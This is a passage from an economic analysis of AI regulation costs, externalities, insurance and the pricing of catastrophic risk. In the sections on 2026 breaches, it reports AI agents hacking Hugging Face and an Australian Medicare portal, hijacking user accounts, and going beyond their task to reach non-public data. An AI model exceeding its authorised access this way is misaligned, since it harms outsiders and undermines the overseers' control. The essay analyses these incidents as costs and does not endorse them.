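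Most of the lost revenue comes from banned products, because the companies that close under these costs are those with the lowest revenues. The consultants assumed that a central regulator would ban 3.2% of AI companies and that sector regulators would ban half as many because they know their industries better. The estimated loss from bans is therefore twice as large under a central regulator, and the consultants said this result was driven by their assumptions.

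Counting a ban this way can make a beneficial ban look like a cost. Suppose a credit-scoring tool brings its developer £1 million a year in revenue and wrongly denies people loans that would have been worth £3 million to them. If the government bans it, the model includes only the £1 million loss. But the developer's profit was only £100,000, its staff and computers can do other work, and some lenders will buy a different tool. Unless the lenders lose a great deal by switching, society is better off. Frontier Economics could not put a figure on prevented harm, so it discussed it in words and warned readers not to look at the numbers alone.

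The consultants quantified only one benefit of regulation: people who trust AI more may buy more of it. This is a gain in sales for AI companies, and the consultants thought they might have overestimated it. Among the costs, they counted buyers who give up a product when its price rises but not the extra money paid by those who keep buying, which is a transfer to the developer but a loss to those buyers.

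They also estimated costs for two other groups. A central regulator would cost about £38 million to set up, and its 500 staff would cost roughly £100,000 each, or £50 million in total, per year. More than 100,000 companies that build AI for their own use might also have to comply, and just reading the rules could cost them £37 million in total.

Frontier Economics gave three reasons why the true costs could be higher than its estimate. AI companies tend to be unusually productive, so losing some of them could lower productivity across the economy. Other industries that use AI to make their own products would also lose value. The model also leaves out the wider benefits of research that AI companies might cut. All three reasons are plausible, but they concern only the benefits of AI. The model also omits harms from AI, which could be just as large.

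### Small developers and the laws on frontier models

On November 30, 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed threshold that would apply federal safety rules to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use about 100 times as much computing, so the rules would also cover smaller companies and independent developers. Large companies could absorb the costs more easily and gain an advantage.

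The estimates from Britain and California support part of this argument. In the British model, a small company pays about a quarter as much as a large one but probably earns far less than a quarter as much. On the California agency's form, running costs are $16,377 a year for a small business and $20,431 for a typical one. These rules mostly cover selling or using AI rather than training the most advanced models, but reporting and legal advice have fixed costs there too.

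A low threshold can be worthwhile even if it burdens small developers more heavily. Suppose the rules cost every developer $1 million a year, and lowering the threshold brings in 50 developers that each spend $20 million a year. Each would pay 5% of its budget, compared with 0.1% for a company that spends $1 billion. The direct cost to society is $50 million a year, and the lower threshold is worthwhile if it prevents more than that in expected losses. If some of the 50 close, the profits that move to larger rivals are a transfer rather than a cost to society, but customers lose whatever those developers did better or more cheaply, and weaker competition may raise prices.

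Supporters of a low threshold can reply that the harm a model causes doesn't depend on the size of the company that made it. Amodei's case for federal rules includes the risk of biological attacks, and a small developer's model could help with one if it were capable enough. That reply works only if models near the threshold are that capable. Lawmakers could also reduce the burden on smaller developers, for instance by requiring a short test for dangerous abilities and applying the full rules only to models that fail it.

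Much of the cost of state laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, depends on what companies already do. California's SB 53 lets these companies design their own ways of managing risk and requires them to disclose the evidence (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. A company that already tests its models for help with biological weapons mainly has to pay for writing and legal review, while one that doesn't may also have to pay for the tests. The number of companies covered is also unsettled, since Singer and colleagues treat who should be subject to such laws as a question California still has to work out.

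A main purpose of SB 53 is to produce evidence for better policies later. Many incident reports will lead to nothing, but one that leads to a cheap fix across the industry could be worth far more than the hours spent writing it.

### How far off the predictions can be

Official estimates of paperwork can be too low or too high. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed 200 of them. Rinehart reports that one was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. In 76 cases the agencies hadn't converted the hours into money. Agencies often relied on their own staff's judgement and had few ways to check an estimate once companies started to comply.

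An estimate of a bill's cost can depend more on how many businesses the bill covers than on how many hours each spends complying. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) discusses AB 1018, another California bill on automated decisions. Its definitions were so broad that the State Water Board warned it might cover Excel workbooks. Misjudging whether a spreadsheet counts can cause a much larger error than misjudging the hours a risk assessment takes.

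Companies may also find cheaper ways to comply, as Anthropic did when it cut the computing overhead of its classifiers more than twentyfold. An estimate based on the first year's methods will then be too high. But if many people use their right to opt out, an estimate that covers only the initial programming will be too low.

Once businesses have complied with California's rules on automated decisions for a year, their actual costs can be compared with the predicted costs. The comparison should use the prediction for the final rules. If businesses spend $143 million in the first year, the original prediction of $835 million will look like a gross overestimate, even though the predicted hours per business will have been exactly right. The agency would need to ask businesses how many hours they spent on compliance and how many of those they would have spent anyway.

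| Estimate | Whose costs it includes | Period | Benefits in money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behnke and colleagues | Businesses with employees in California | First year and ten-year forecast | Less cybercrime; nothing for automated decisions |
| California Privacy Protection Agency, final rules | The same, with fewer businesses under the automated-decision rules | Ten years | Less cybercrime; nothing for automated decisions |
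| Rinehart, California rules | Businesses covered by the state's privacy law | Ten years | None |
| US reporting rule, via Rinehart | Up to 15 AI developers, in hours | One year | None in the hours figure |
| Frontier Economics | British AI sellers, companies building their own AI, regulators and some buyers | Ten years | Extra AI sales from greater trust; nothing for prevented harm |

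## Which losses to outsiders do the estimates leave out?

Most published estimates put no value on the losses that safety measures prevent for outsiders, meaning people and organisations that neither build nor buy the AI system. California's estimate of avoided cybercrime is an exception, but it contains a large error. Outsiders' losses can be substantial even without catastrophes. They are hard to find because they are spread across many victims and usually nobody adds them up.

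### Who paid for two breaches in 2026

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent used a malicious dataset to run its own code on one of the company's machines. It then stole credentials and moved through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. When Hugging Face published this account on July 16, it didn't know which AI model was behind the attack.

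Hugging Face's staff worked around the clock to remove the intruder, replace stolen credentials and rebuild machines. The company also hired outside forensic specialists. SANS Institute, which trains security staff, says Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure because code the agent left behind looked just like real attack tools.

Other outsiders lost time too. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens, the keys that let programs use an account, and to check their accounts for unusual activity. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had already hijacked some users' accounts in May. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services* that the agent had breached other services as well.

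There seems to be no published figure for what any of this cost, but an invented example shows who could bear most of it. Suppose 50 employees each spent 80 hours on the response at $100 an hour, and the forensic specialists charged $500,000. Hugging Face's cost would be $900,000. If a million users each spent ten minutes replacing tokens, and their time was worth $30 an hour, they would lose another $5 million. That is about 85% of the total, and none of it would appear in Hugging Face's accounts. If only 100,000 users replaced their tokens, they would lose $500,000, less than the company.

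The second breach happened in Australia. On June 19, OpenAI had an internal agent research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

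Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the work that followed. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on September 10, 83 days after the breach. The agency's security staff noticed the email the next day, and analysts worked overnight to investigate. The government then set up a taskforce and a rapid review by several agencies. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reported that three other government systems might also have been compromised. Taxpayers paid for the staff time, and again there seems to be no published total.

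Only part of this spending was a loss caused by the agents. Both organisations had security flaws that they would have needed to fix eventually, and learning about a flaw has some value. If Services Australia would have spent $50,000 fixing the flaw anyway, that money doesn't belong in the cost of the incident. The cost does include the emergency investigation and the risk that someone else used the flaw during the 83 days before OpenAI reported it.

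A 2024 software failure that didn't involve AI agents gives a sense of how large such losses can become. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed its customers' computers and disrupted air travel. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives estimated costs of more than $5 billion for US firms and about $13 billion worldwide. An estimate of firms' losses doesn't include the time lost by a passenger who missed a flight and had never bought anything from CrowdStrike.

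### What the market already corrects

Developers have some reason to prevent harm even if no law requires it. A business that uses an unsafe model can lose customers or pay fines, so it will pay more for a safer one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out how much safety this incentive produces.

Tsoy's model has one AI developer and several competing businesses that use its model. One of his examples is travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each agency over the fee, and each agency decides whether to do further training with its own data. Finally, the agencies compete for customers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

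a + b / (safety data)^β

Here, a is the cost with perfect safety training, b measures how much accidents add to that cost when there is little training, and β measures how quickly more data reduces them. Each additional piece of data helps less than the one before, so an agency stops adding data when the next piece costs more than it saves.

Tsoy's main result is that competition makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. When one agency becomes safer, its costs fall and it takes customers from the others. The agency counts this whole gain when deciding how much to invest, even though part of it comes from its rivals.

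The size of the effect depends on the number of agencies, m, and on how similar their services are, γ, which runs from 0 for unrelated services to 1 for identical ones. The benefit of extra safety to one agency, divided by the benefit to the whole industry, is

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

With five agencies and γ = 0.5, this is 2.33. If β is 1, each agency's total safety data is √2.33 ≈ 1.53 times the amount that would maximise joint profits.

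The agencies' customers also gain when lower costs reduce prices. If the calculation includes that gain, the agencies in this example invest about 3% less than is best for everyone. If their services are more alike, with γ = 0.8, they invest about 9% too much. More competitors can also reduce safety, because each agency then earns less from becoming safer.

The developer may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose it could do $6 million of safety training that would save five agencies $2 million each, leaving the industry $4 million better off. If the developer can get only half of the savings through higher fees, it earns $5 million, which is $1 million less than the training costs, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would be willing to pay more between them, but each negotiates its fee separately.

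In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety never reduces total safety investment, but a very strict minimum can make the agencies give up AI or drive the developer out of the market. The customers would then lose whatever they gained from cheaper services.

Tsoy also assumes that more safety data never makes a model less useful. That is optimistic, since some safety training has greatly reduced reasoning models' scores. He considers only smaller, more frequent errors, and writes that his analysis "does not account for catastrophic risks posed by the models".

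His main measure of welfare also excludes direct harm to the agencies' customers. He adds it in an appendix and finds that counting it can lower the best level of safety investment. Safer AI is cheaper to use, so businesses sell more, and more sales can mean more accidents because training can't prevent them all. But if training can prevent most of the harm, counting it raises the best level. The appendix still leaves out harm to people who buy nothing from the agencies.

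### Losses that never reach a customer

Tsoy's mechanism works only if the developer's customers eventually bear some of the harm. It wouldn't have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running its own agent and no business customer suffered an accident. OpenAI expanded its monitoring afterwards, so developers respond to other pressures, such as bad publicity and the threat of regulation. Australia's government now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027. But these pressures came after outsiders had already suffered the loss, and nothing ensures that they are proportionate to it.

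| Loss | Who bears it first | How it could affect the developer's income |
|---|---|---|
| A travel agency's chatbot gives bad advice | The agency's customer | The agency loses business and pays less for the AI model |
| An agent breaches a company during a developer's internal test | The company and its users | Through publicity, regulation or compensation |
| A scammer uses a cloned voice | The victim | Through publicity or regulation, if anyone identifies the AI model |
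| Hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant | The applicant | Only if the employer notices or the applicant complains |
| A data centre raises local electricity bills | Its neighbours | Hardly at all |

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) list eight harms that might be externalities: pressure on electricity and water supplies, job losses, environmental damage, misinformation, discrimination, loss of privacy, cyberattacks and catastrophic risk. For each harm, they explain who bears it and why it is hard to measure. Victims of cyberattacks, for example, bear the direct losses and legal costs, and then pay more for insurance and security. Faivre and Cen don't put a total value on any of the eight.

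Some items on the list are partly transfers. Faivre and Cen report that the utility AEP Ohio told households to expect their electricity bills to rise by $27 from June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. If the electricity costs no more to produce, the $27 is a transfer from the household to the power company. Society as a whole loses only if the extra demand requires new power stations and lines, causes pollution or makes people go without electricity they need.

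Job losses need the same care. Faivre and Cen say that replacing workers isn't in itself an externality but can have wider effects. When a company replaces an employee with software, the government may lose $5,000 a year in payroll tax. The company's saving or someone else's higher taxes may offset that loss, but the months the employee spends looking for work are a real loss.

The list covers harms from AI in general, and a safety measure should be credited only with the part of each harm that it prevents. Monitoring an AI agent may prevent cyberattacks, but it doesn't help a worker who loses a job to that agent, and it increases electricity use. If monitoring would stop 60% of a $50 million expected loss from breaches, its benefit is $30 million, however large the other seven harms are.

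### Jackson's four scenarios

Brian Jackson of RAND, a research organisation, expects accidents to become a normal part of using AI, because people are connecting unpredictable systems to networks that are already complicated. He therefore judges AI's value to a country or company by the benefit left after subtracting the cost of those accidents.

Jackson describes four possible futures in which AI brings the same large benefits. In the first, accidents are small and the net benefit is large. In the second, accidents are frequent or serious enough to cancel most of the benefit. In the third, the harm from accidents slightly exceeds the benefits, and in the fourth, it far exceeds them. He gives no dollar values or probabilities, so these are illustrations rather than forecasts.

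He does use one number, a 5% difference in accident costs. A country or company that gets advanced AI second can eventually overtake the leader in the second and third futures if its accident costs are that much lower. To reproduce the effect with invented amounts, suppose AI brings benefits worth 100 a year and the follower starts five years after the leader.

| Accident costs per year | Leader's net benefit per year | Follower's net benefit per year | When the follower's total overtakes |
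|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +90 | +90.5 | After 905 years |
| 95 | +5 | +9.75 | After about 10 years |
| 103 | −3 | +2.15 | As soon as it starts |

The follower's advantage matters only if accidents cost nearly as much as AI is worth, or more. At an accident cost of 10, a 5% saving is almost irrelevant to the race, though it may still be worth having. The comparison also assumes that the leader's accidents don't harm the follower during the first five years. Jackson acknowledges that they might, in which case the follower would have to make up those losses before it gained an advantage. His illustration also leaves out the cost of the precautions that produce the 5% saving.

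Jackson deliberately ignores how gains and losses are divided within a country. In his most favourable future, some people could therefore receive most of the benefits while others suffer most of the accidents. If the total is positive, the winners could compensate the losers, but they may not.

When RAND published the paper on July 6, Jackson wrote that known accidents had been fairly cheap and had mostly affected whoever caused them. OpenAI's agent had breached the Medicare portal 17 days earlier, but Australia didn't learn of it until September. Any estimate based on known incidents will miss some that have already happened. It may also overweight dramatic incidents, since nobody reports the many times an agent works without trouble.

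### What safeguards cost outsiders

Safeguards themselves impose costs on outsiders, such as pollution from generating the electricity that monitoring uses. These costs make safety more expensive than developers report.

A rough calculation suggests that the carbon damage from a monitor's electricity is small compared with the developer's own bill. Suppose the work that a company monitors uses 100 megawatts, and monitoring adds 20%, or about 175,000 megawatt-hours a year. If each megawatt-hour causes 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and each tonne does $100 of damage that nobody pays for, the outside cost is about $7 million a year. If the company spends $200 million a year on computing for the monitor, including the damage raises the cost of monitoring by 3.5%, and a 20% overhead becomes about 20.7%. All the inputs except the 20% are assumptions, and dirtier electricity would raise the result.

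Even the $7 million may be too high. If chips are scarce and the monitor displaces other work, total electricity use barely changes. An analyst who counts both the extra pollution and the full value of the lost work is using two different baselines. Chip manufacturing would add to pollution and electronic waste only if monitoring leads the company to buy more chips than it would have otherwise.

Safeguards can also harm the people who help make them. In January 2023, TIME reported that OpenAI had hired an outsourcing company, Sama, whose workers in Kenya labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI needed the labels to train a system that detects such text. It agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home about $1.32 to $2. One worker described recurring visions after reading a graphic passage. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early.

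In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on content for Facebook, TikTok or ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form a union. That July, former workers on the OpenAI project asked Kenya's parliament to investigate their conditions.

These workers were paid to help build the safeguard, so they weren't strictly outsiders. The contract price would already have included their distress if they had known what the work involved and been paid enough to make up for it. Their low wages and later complaints make that doubtful. OpenAI's contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000, and about three dozen people did the work. If 12 of them later needed treatment costing $3,000 each, that would add $36,000, or 18%, not counting the suffering itself.

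Developers can now avoid some of this work by using feedback from AI models, which Tsoy lists alongside human labelling as a way to collect safety data. This probably reduces the distress each safeguard causes, but people still have to check difficult cases, and a developer's computing overhead doesn't measure how those people are treated.

A safeguard can hinder the victims of an attack. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intruder's activity with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model, and ran it on their own machines. The delay hurt Hugging Face as a user, but a longer one could also have harmed the people whose data it stores. Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

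### What outsiders gain from AI

Outsiders also benefit from AI, and a restriction can take some of those benefits away. An estimate that counts the harm an agent might do to outsiders should also count these lost benefits.

Hugging Face's users also benefited from AI they did not pay for when the company responded to its breach. The company used AI to spot the intrusion and work through more than 17,000 recorded events, and says it did in hours what would usually take days. Knowledge can also spread beyond the company that produces it. Faivre and Cen mention this as a benefit but use "externality" only for harms, so their list of externalities leaves it out. Jackson notes that countries can benefit from AI that other countries have adopted.

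Suppose a company pays $20,000 to use an AI model to find and fix a flaw in free software, and the fix saves the software's other users $300,000 in expected losses. If a safeguard blocks the work, the company may lose very little, while the other users lose up to $300,000. If another model finds the same flaw a month later, those users lose only a month of protection. They may even be better off with the safeguard if it also stops an attacker from finding the flaw first.

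Monitoring that rarely interrupts legitimate work withholds much less of this benefit than a delay does. Counting all economic growth from AI as a benefit to outsiders would also count some losses twice, because much of that growth goes to developers and their customers, whose losses from a restriction an analyst would already have counted.

Small omissions can change the result when costs and benefits are close. The hypothetical $10 million safeguard described earlier left society $1 million better off. Suppose the analyst adds four items that the first calculation missed, including losses to the users of companies that an agent would have breached.

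| In $ million | Society |
|---|---|
| Original result | +1.0 |
| Pollution from the monitor's electricity | −0.2 |
| Harm to people who label data | −0.1 |
| Benefits that outsiders no longer receive | −1.5 |
| Avoided losses to users of breached companies | +2.0 |
| New result | +1.2 |

An analyst who added only the three costs would get −$0.8 million and reject the safeguard. Adding only the avoided losses would give +$3 million, which might lead the analyst to approve a more expensive version that wasn't worth having.

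## How can a small chance of catastrophe enter the account?

An AI developer cannot pay more than it is worth, so most of the cost of a very large accident falls on other people. Suppose a developer worth $800 billion causes $5 trillion in damage. Even if courts hold it fully liable and sell everything it owns, the victims recover only 16% of their losses and bear the other $4.2 trillion. They would probably recover less, because much of an AI company's value lies in its staff and expected profits, which could disappear after such an accident.

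This limit also weakens the company's reason to prevent the accident. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of the accident from 0.2% to 0.1%. Society's expected losses fall by $5 billion a year (0.1% of $5 trillion), but the company's fall by only $0.8 billion. The safeguard leaves society $3 billion a year better off and the company $1.2 billion worse off. The company would also gain nothing from a measure that reduced the damage from $5 trillion to $1 trillion, since it would go bankrupt either way.

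### What liability and insurance can restore

Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it can't afford to pay for the harm it causes. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that compulsory insurance can partly correct this. Suppose a small developer worth $1 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident. Without insurance, its own expected loss is $10 million a year. If the law makes it insure the full $10 billion, its annual premium will be at least $100 million. Halving the risk would then save it about $50 million a year instead of $5 million, if the insurer notices the improvement and lowers the premium. The law has to require the insurance because the developer has little reason to insure against losses it would never have to pay.

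Insurance can't cover a $5 trillion accident. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, estimates that commercial insurers will cover at most about $20 billion for one firm, or 0.4% of the damage. The combined financial reserves of all US property and casualty insurers, about $1.1 trillion, would cover 22%. Existing policies also exclude many of the most likely catastrophes, such as failures of critical infrastructure. No one can insure against human extinction or sue for damages after it.

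Using figures from 2025, Trout concluded that Microsoft and Google's parent company could easily pay $20 billion, but that many AI start-ups couldn't. The largest start-ups have grown a great deal since then, so they would now have less trouble paying $20 billion, but not $5 trillion.

Trout was surprised to find that being judgment-proof was not the main reason AI companies take too little care. He doubted that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover accidents. He thought competition for customers mattered more. Customers notice frequent errors and reward companies for fixing them, but they can't easily reward a company for preventing a disaster that probably wouldn't have happened anyway.

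Trout therefore proposes compulsory insurance only for the few most advanced developers and only for catastrophes, with cover of at least $2 billion each. A developer couldn't use its own insurer. Insurers told him they might charge 6–10% of the maximum payout for cover of a few hundred million dollars, and he expects few to offer more than $500 million. The developers would probably have to set up a shared insurer, as nuclear power companies did, or the government could make insurers form one.

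Such an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that lacked basic protections, and could pay for safety research that no single company wants to fund. If a $2 billion accident and a $5 trillion accident have similar causes, preventing the smaller helps prevent the larger. But insurance covers accidents rather than deliberate attacks, and it can make an insured company less careful. Insurers may also not be able to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. Trout replies that insurers could still base premiums on the scale of a company's operations, which would at least discourage the company from expanding too fast.

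Trout suggests that the government could charge the premium for losses that no insurer will cover. In the first example, a 0.1% yearly chance of leaving victims with $4.2 trillion in unpaid losses would mean a charge of $4.2 billion a year. The charge would work like Pigou's tax, but the government would first have to estimate the 0.1% chance.

### Why a central estimate misses the tail

When several outcomes are possible, an analyst multiplies each loss by its probability and adds the results to get the expected loss. In this invented example, an AI system has three possible outcomes in a year:

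| Losses in the year | Probability | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 90% | $9 million |
| $1 billion | 9.9% | $99 million |
| $5 trillion | 0.1% | $5,000 million |
| Total | 100% | $5,108 million |

The central case is a loss of $10 million, which is both the most likely outcome and the median. An analyst who reports only that case leaves out more than 99% of the expected loss. The rarest outcome accounts for 98% of the expected loss.

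Averaging past losses doesn't solve the problem. Twenty years of records have a 98% chance of containing no $5 trillion accident. Even with accurate records, the average would then be around $108 million a year, about 2% of the true expected loss.

Including the small chance of catastrophe makes the total depend on a probability nobody has measured. If the chance of the $5 trillion loss is 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the expected loss falls from $5.1 billion to about $158 million. Leaving the row out doesn't avoid this uncertainty, because it amounts to assuming a probability of zero.

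### How much Jones would spend

The economist Charles Jones applied the same reasoning to the risk that AI kills everyone. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at around $10 million. This value reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

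At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than US income per person of about $85,000. If people have twenty years to deal with the risk, they could each pay $5,000 a year, or nearly 6% of GDP. Jones says that about 5% could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

Jones compares this with Covid-19, which by his rough figure killed about 0.3% of those infected or at risk. The US gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP through reduced activity. The comparison shows that people will accept large costs to avoid death but, as he acknowledges, it doesn't show that 4% was the right amount.

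His full model adds the effect of spending. The chance of extinction is

(1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × (1 − ξ)^G

Here, δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and G is total spending measured in years of GDP. Spending one year's GDP would remove a share ξ of the removable risk. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both 50%, and people have ten years before the danger arrives. Jones also accounts for how giving up money hurts more when people have less left.

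His baseline answer is that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. He then changed one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Lower value | Best spending | Higher value | Best spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending | 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 2% | 23.2% of GDP |
| Share of risk that spending can remove | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
| Share of removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |
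| Value of a statistical life | $5 million | 8.3% | $15 million | 20.2% |

The first two assumptions matter most, and both affect how much risk spending can remove. If the risk is 1% and spending can remove only a fifth of it, spending can lower the risk by only 0.2 percentage points.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in about a third, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school.

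### A problem with the model's results

These spending levels appear too high by Jones's own standard. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction of 0.33 percentage points is worth about $33,000 per person.

The mismatch arises because the model includes the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption, while the spending period lasts ten years. His simpler calculation, which spreads $100,000 over twenty years, doesn't have this problem.

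If the cost of all ten years counts, the best spending in the baseline is zero, because the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk above about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the best amount is 8.3% of GDP a year, and at 10% it is 15.8%. This correction would also reduce the share of simulations in which the best spending is at least 1%.

Large spending could still be right, but only if the risk is larger or the spending more effective than Jones assumed. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Even with a 1% risk, spending 1% of GDP for ten years would be worth its cost if it removed about 10% of that risk, but Jones's baseline implies that it would remove about 3%. The first projects might do much better, since a sensible government would start with the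 most promising ones.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) also reach a very large figure in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a risk of catastrophe of about 1%. But they assume the spending would remove the danger completely, so the figure doesn't show how much a government should spend on research that might fail. They also assume that AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, which makes the future much more valuable.

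### Weitzman's argument about fat tails

Jones chose a definite probability for the catastrophe. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that analysts can't safely do this for some dangers, such as climate change. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) shows that uncertainty about the probabilities themselves can make the expected loss unlimited.

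The argument depends on how quickly probabilities fall as losses grow. Suppose a $1 billion loss has a probability of 1%, so it adds $10 million to the expected loss. If every tenfold increase in the size of the loss makes it twenty times less likely, a $10 billion loss adds $5 million, a $100 billion loss adds $2.5 million, and so on, and the total approaches $20 million. But if every tenfold increase makes the loss only five times less likely, the next three losses add $20 million, $40 million and $80 million, and the total keeps growing as long as the analyst includes larger losses.

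A distribution has a fat tail if the probabilities of increasingly extreme outcomes fall slowly, which Weitzman defines as more slowly than exponentially. Limited data tends to produce a fat tail, because an analyst who has seen only a few outcomes doesn't know how widely they can vary, and has to allow for the possibility that they vary much more than the data suggests. Extreme events are so rare that more data does little to rule this out.

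Weitzman used estimates of a 5% chance that the world would eventually warm by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures extremely crude. He argued that an analyst can't just pick some unlikely temperature and assume that anything above it doesn't matter.

He measured losses by their effect on people's welfare, and losing a dollar reduces welfare more when people are poor. In the standard formulas he used, losing all consumption is infinitely bad. To keep the result finite, he set a limit on how much society would pay to avoid the end of civilisation, analogous to the value of a statistical life. The policy advice then depends heavily on this limit, which is probably very large and which nobody knows how to measure.

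### Nordhaus's reply

In a reply, Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, argued that a fat tail isn't enough to produce an unlimited loss. He used a simplified version in which α measures how strongly people dislike becoming poor, and k measures how quickly probabilities fall as consumption approaches zero. A small k means a fatter tail. For α above 1, expected welfare is finite only if

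α < k + 2

The calculation gives a finite answer with α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, but not with α = 3.5 and k = 1. Weitzman's result therefore requires a very fat tail, a very strong dislike of poverty, or both.

Nordhaus also thought the assumption about zero consumption was unrealistic. Suppose an asteroid might destroy all consumption on Earth, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under the standard formula, society should pay even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10²⁰, but real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

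Nordhaus also pointed out that Weitzman's theorem contains no policies. Even an enormous expected loss doesn't justify spending if nothing people do would reduce it. He looked at evidence from the Earth's past climate and economic disasters, and found no sign that the tail was fat enough to make the loss unlimited. Other critics objected that Weitzman had ignored what governments would do to control emissions.

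Nordhaus still agreed that tails can matter a great deal. He gave the example of deciding how far from an earthquake fault people may build. Planning for a once-in-a-century earthquake might require a distance of 100 metres. If planning for rarer earthquakes raises this to 200 metres and then barely changes it, the tail matters but the problem has an answer. If the distance keeps growing, to 400 metres and then 1,000, the problem has no answer. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared far more about his basic ideas than about the particular mathematics.

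If each life has a finite value, the expected loss from AI to people alive today can't be infinite. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so even a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is an expected loss of $3.4 billion. The expected loss is still hard to estimate in practice, because nobody can measure a chance that small.

### Objections to pricing catastrophe

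Many people object that the probabilities are guesses. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe of this kind, so an estimate of 1% or 10% has no track record behind it. Surveying thousands of researchers doesn't fix this, since they may share the same mistaken assumptions. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises Jones and others for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. It argues that economists should also study what such an AI would gain from helping or harming them.

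This is a good reason to distrust a precise answer such as 15.8% of GDP, but a weaker reason to spend nothing, because that choice also depends on a guess about the probability. An analyst can instead show the result for several probabilities and see whether the decision changes. Break-even analysis goes further by calculating how much risk a measure must remove to be worth its cost.

The effect of spending is at least as uncertain as the risk. More money might produce weak research or attract people who relabel their existing work as safety. It could even increase the danger, if what researchers learn also helps companies build more powerful AI. Gan modelled a regulator who fixes the share of computing for safety before knowing how well the research will work. This usually does almost as well as choosing the share afterwards, but the gap can be larger if safety work also speeds up AI progress.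 That supports starting before the uncertainty is resolved, as long as funders check whether a project mainly makes AI more capable.

A more serious objection is that this method can justify almost any cost. Anyone can claim that a favoured measure cuts the chance of disaster by one in a million, and that claim can decide the result even though the effect is too small to test. The invented $10 million safeguard left society $1.2 million better off after the smaller omissions were added. If it also cuts the chance of a $5 trillion accident by one in a million, its net benefit rises to $6.2 million, but if it raises that chance by the same amount, perhaps by helping a less careful rival, society ends up $3.8 million worse off.

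Putting a finite value on each life limits the problem but doesn't solve it. It helps to require a specific explanation of how a measure would prevent the disaster, and to apply the same standard to disasters the measure might cause. Someone who counts a one-in-a-million chance that monitoring prevents a pandemic should also count a similar chance that a delay in AI research prevents scientists from stopping one. Analysts can also report the effect on catastrophic risk separately, so that readers can see whether a measure is worthwhile without it.

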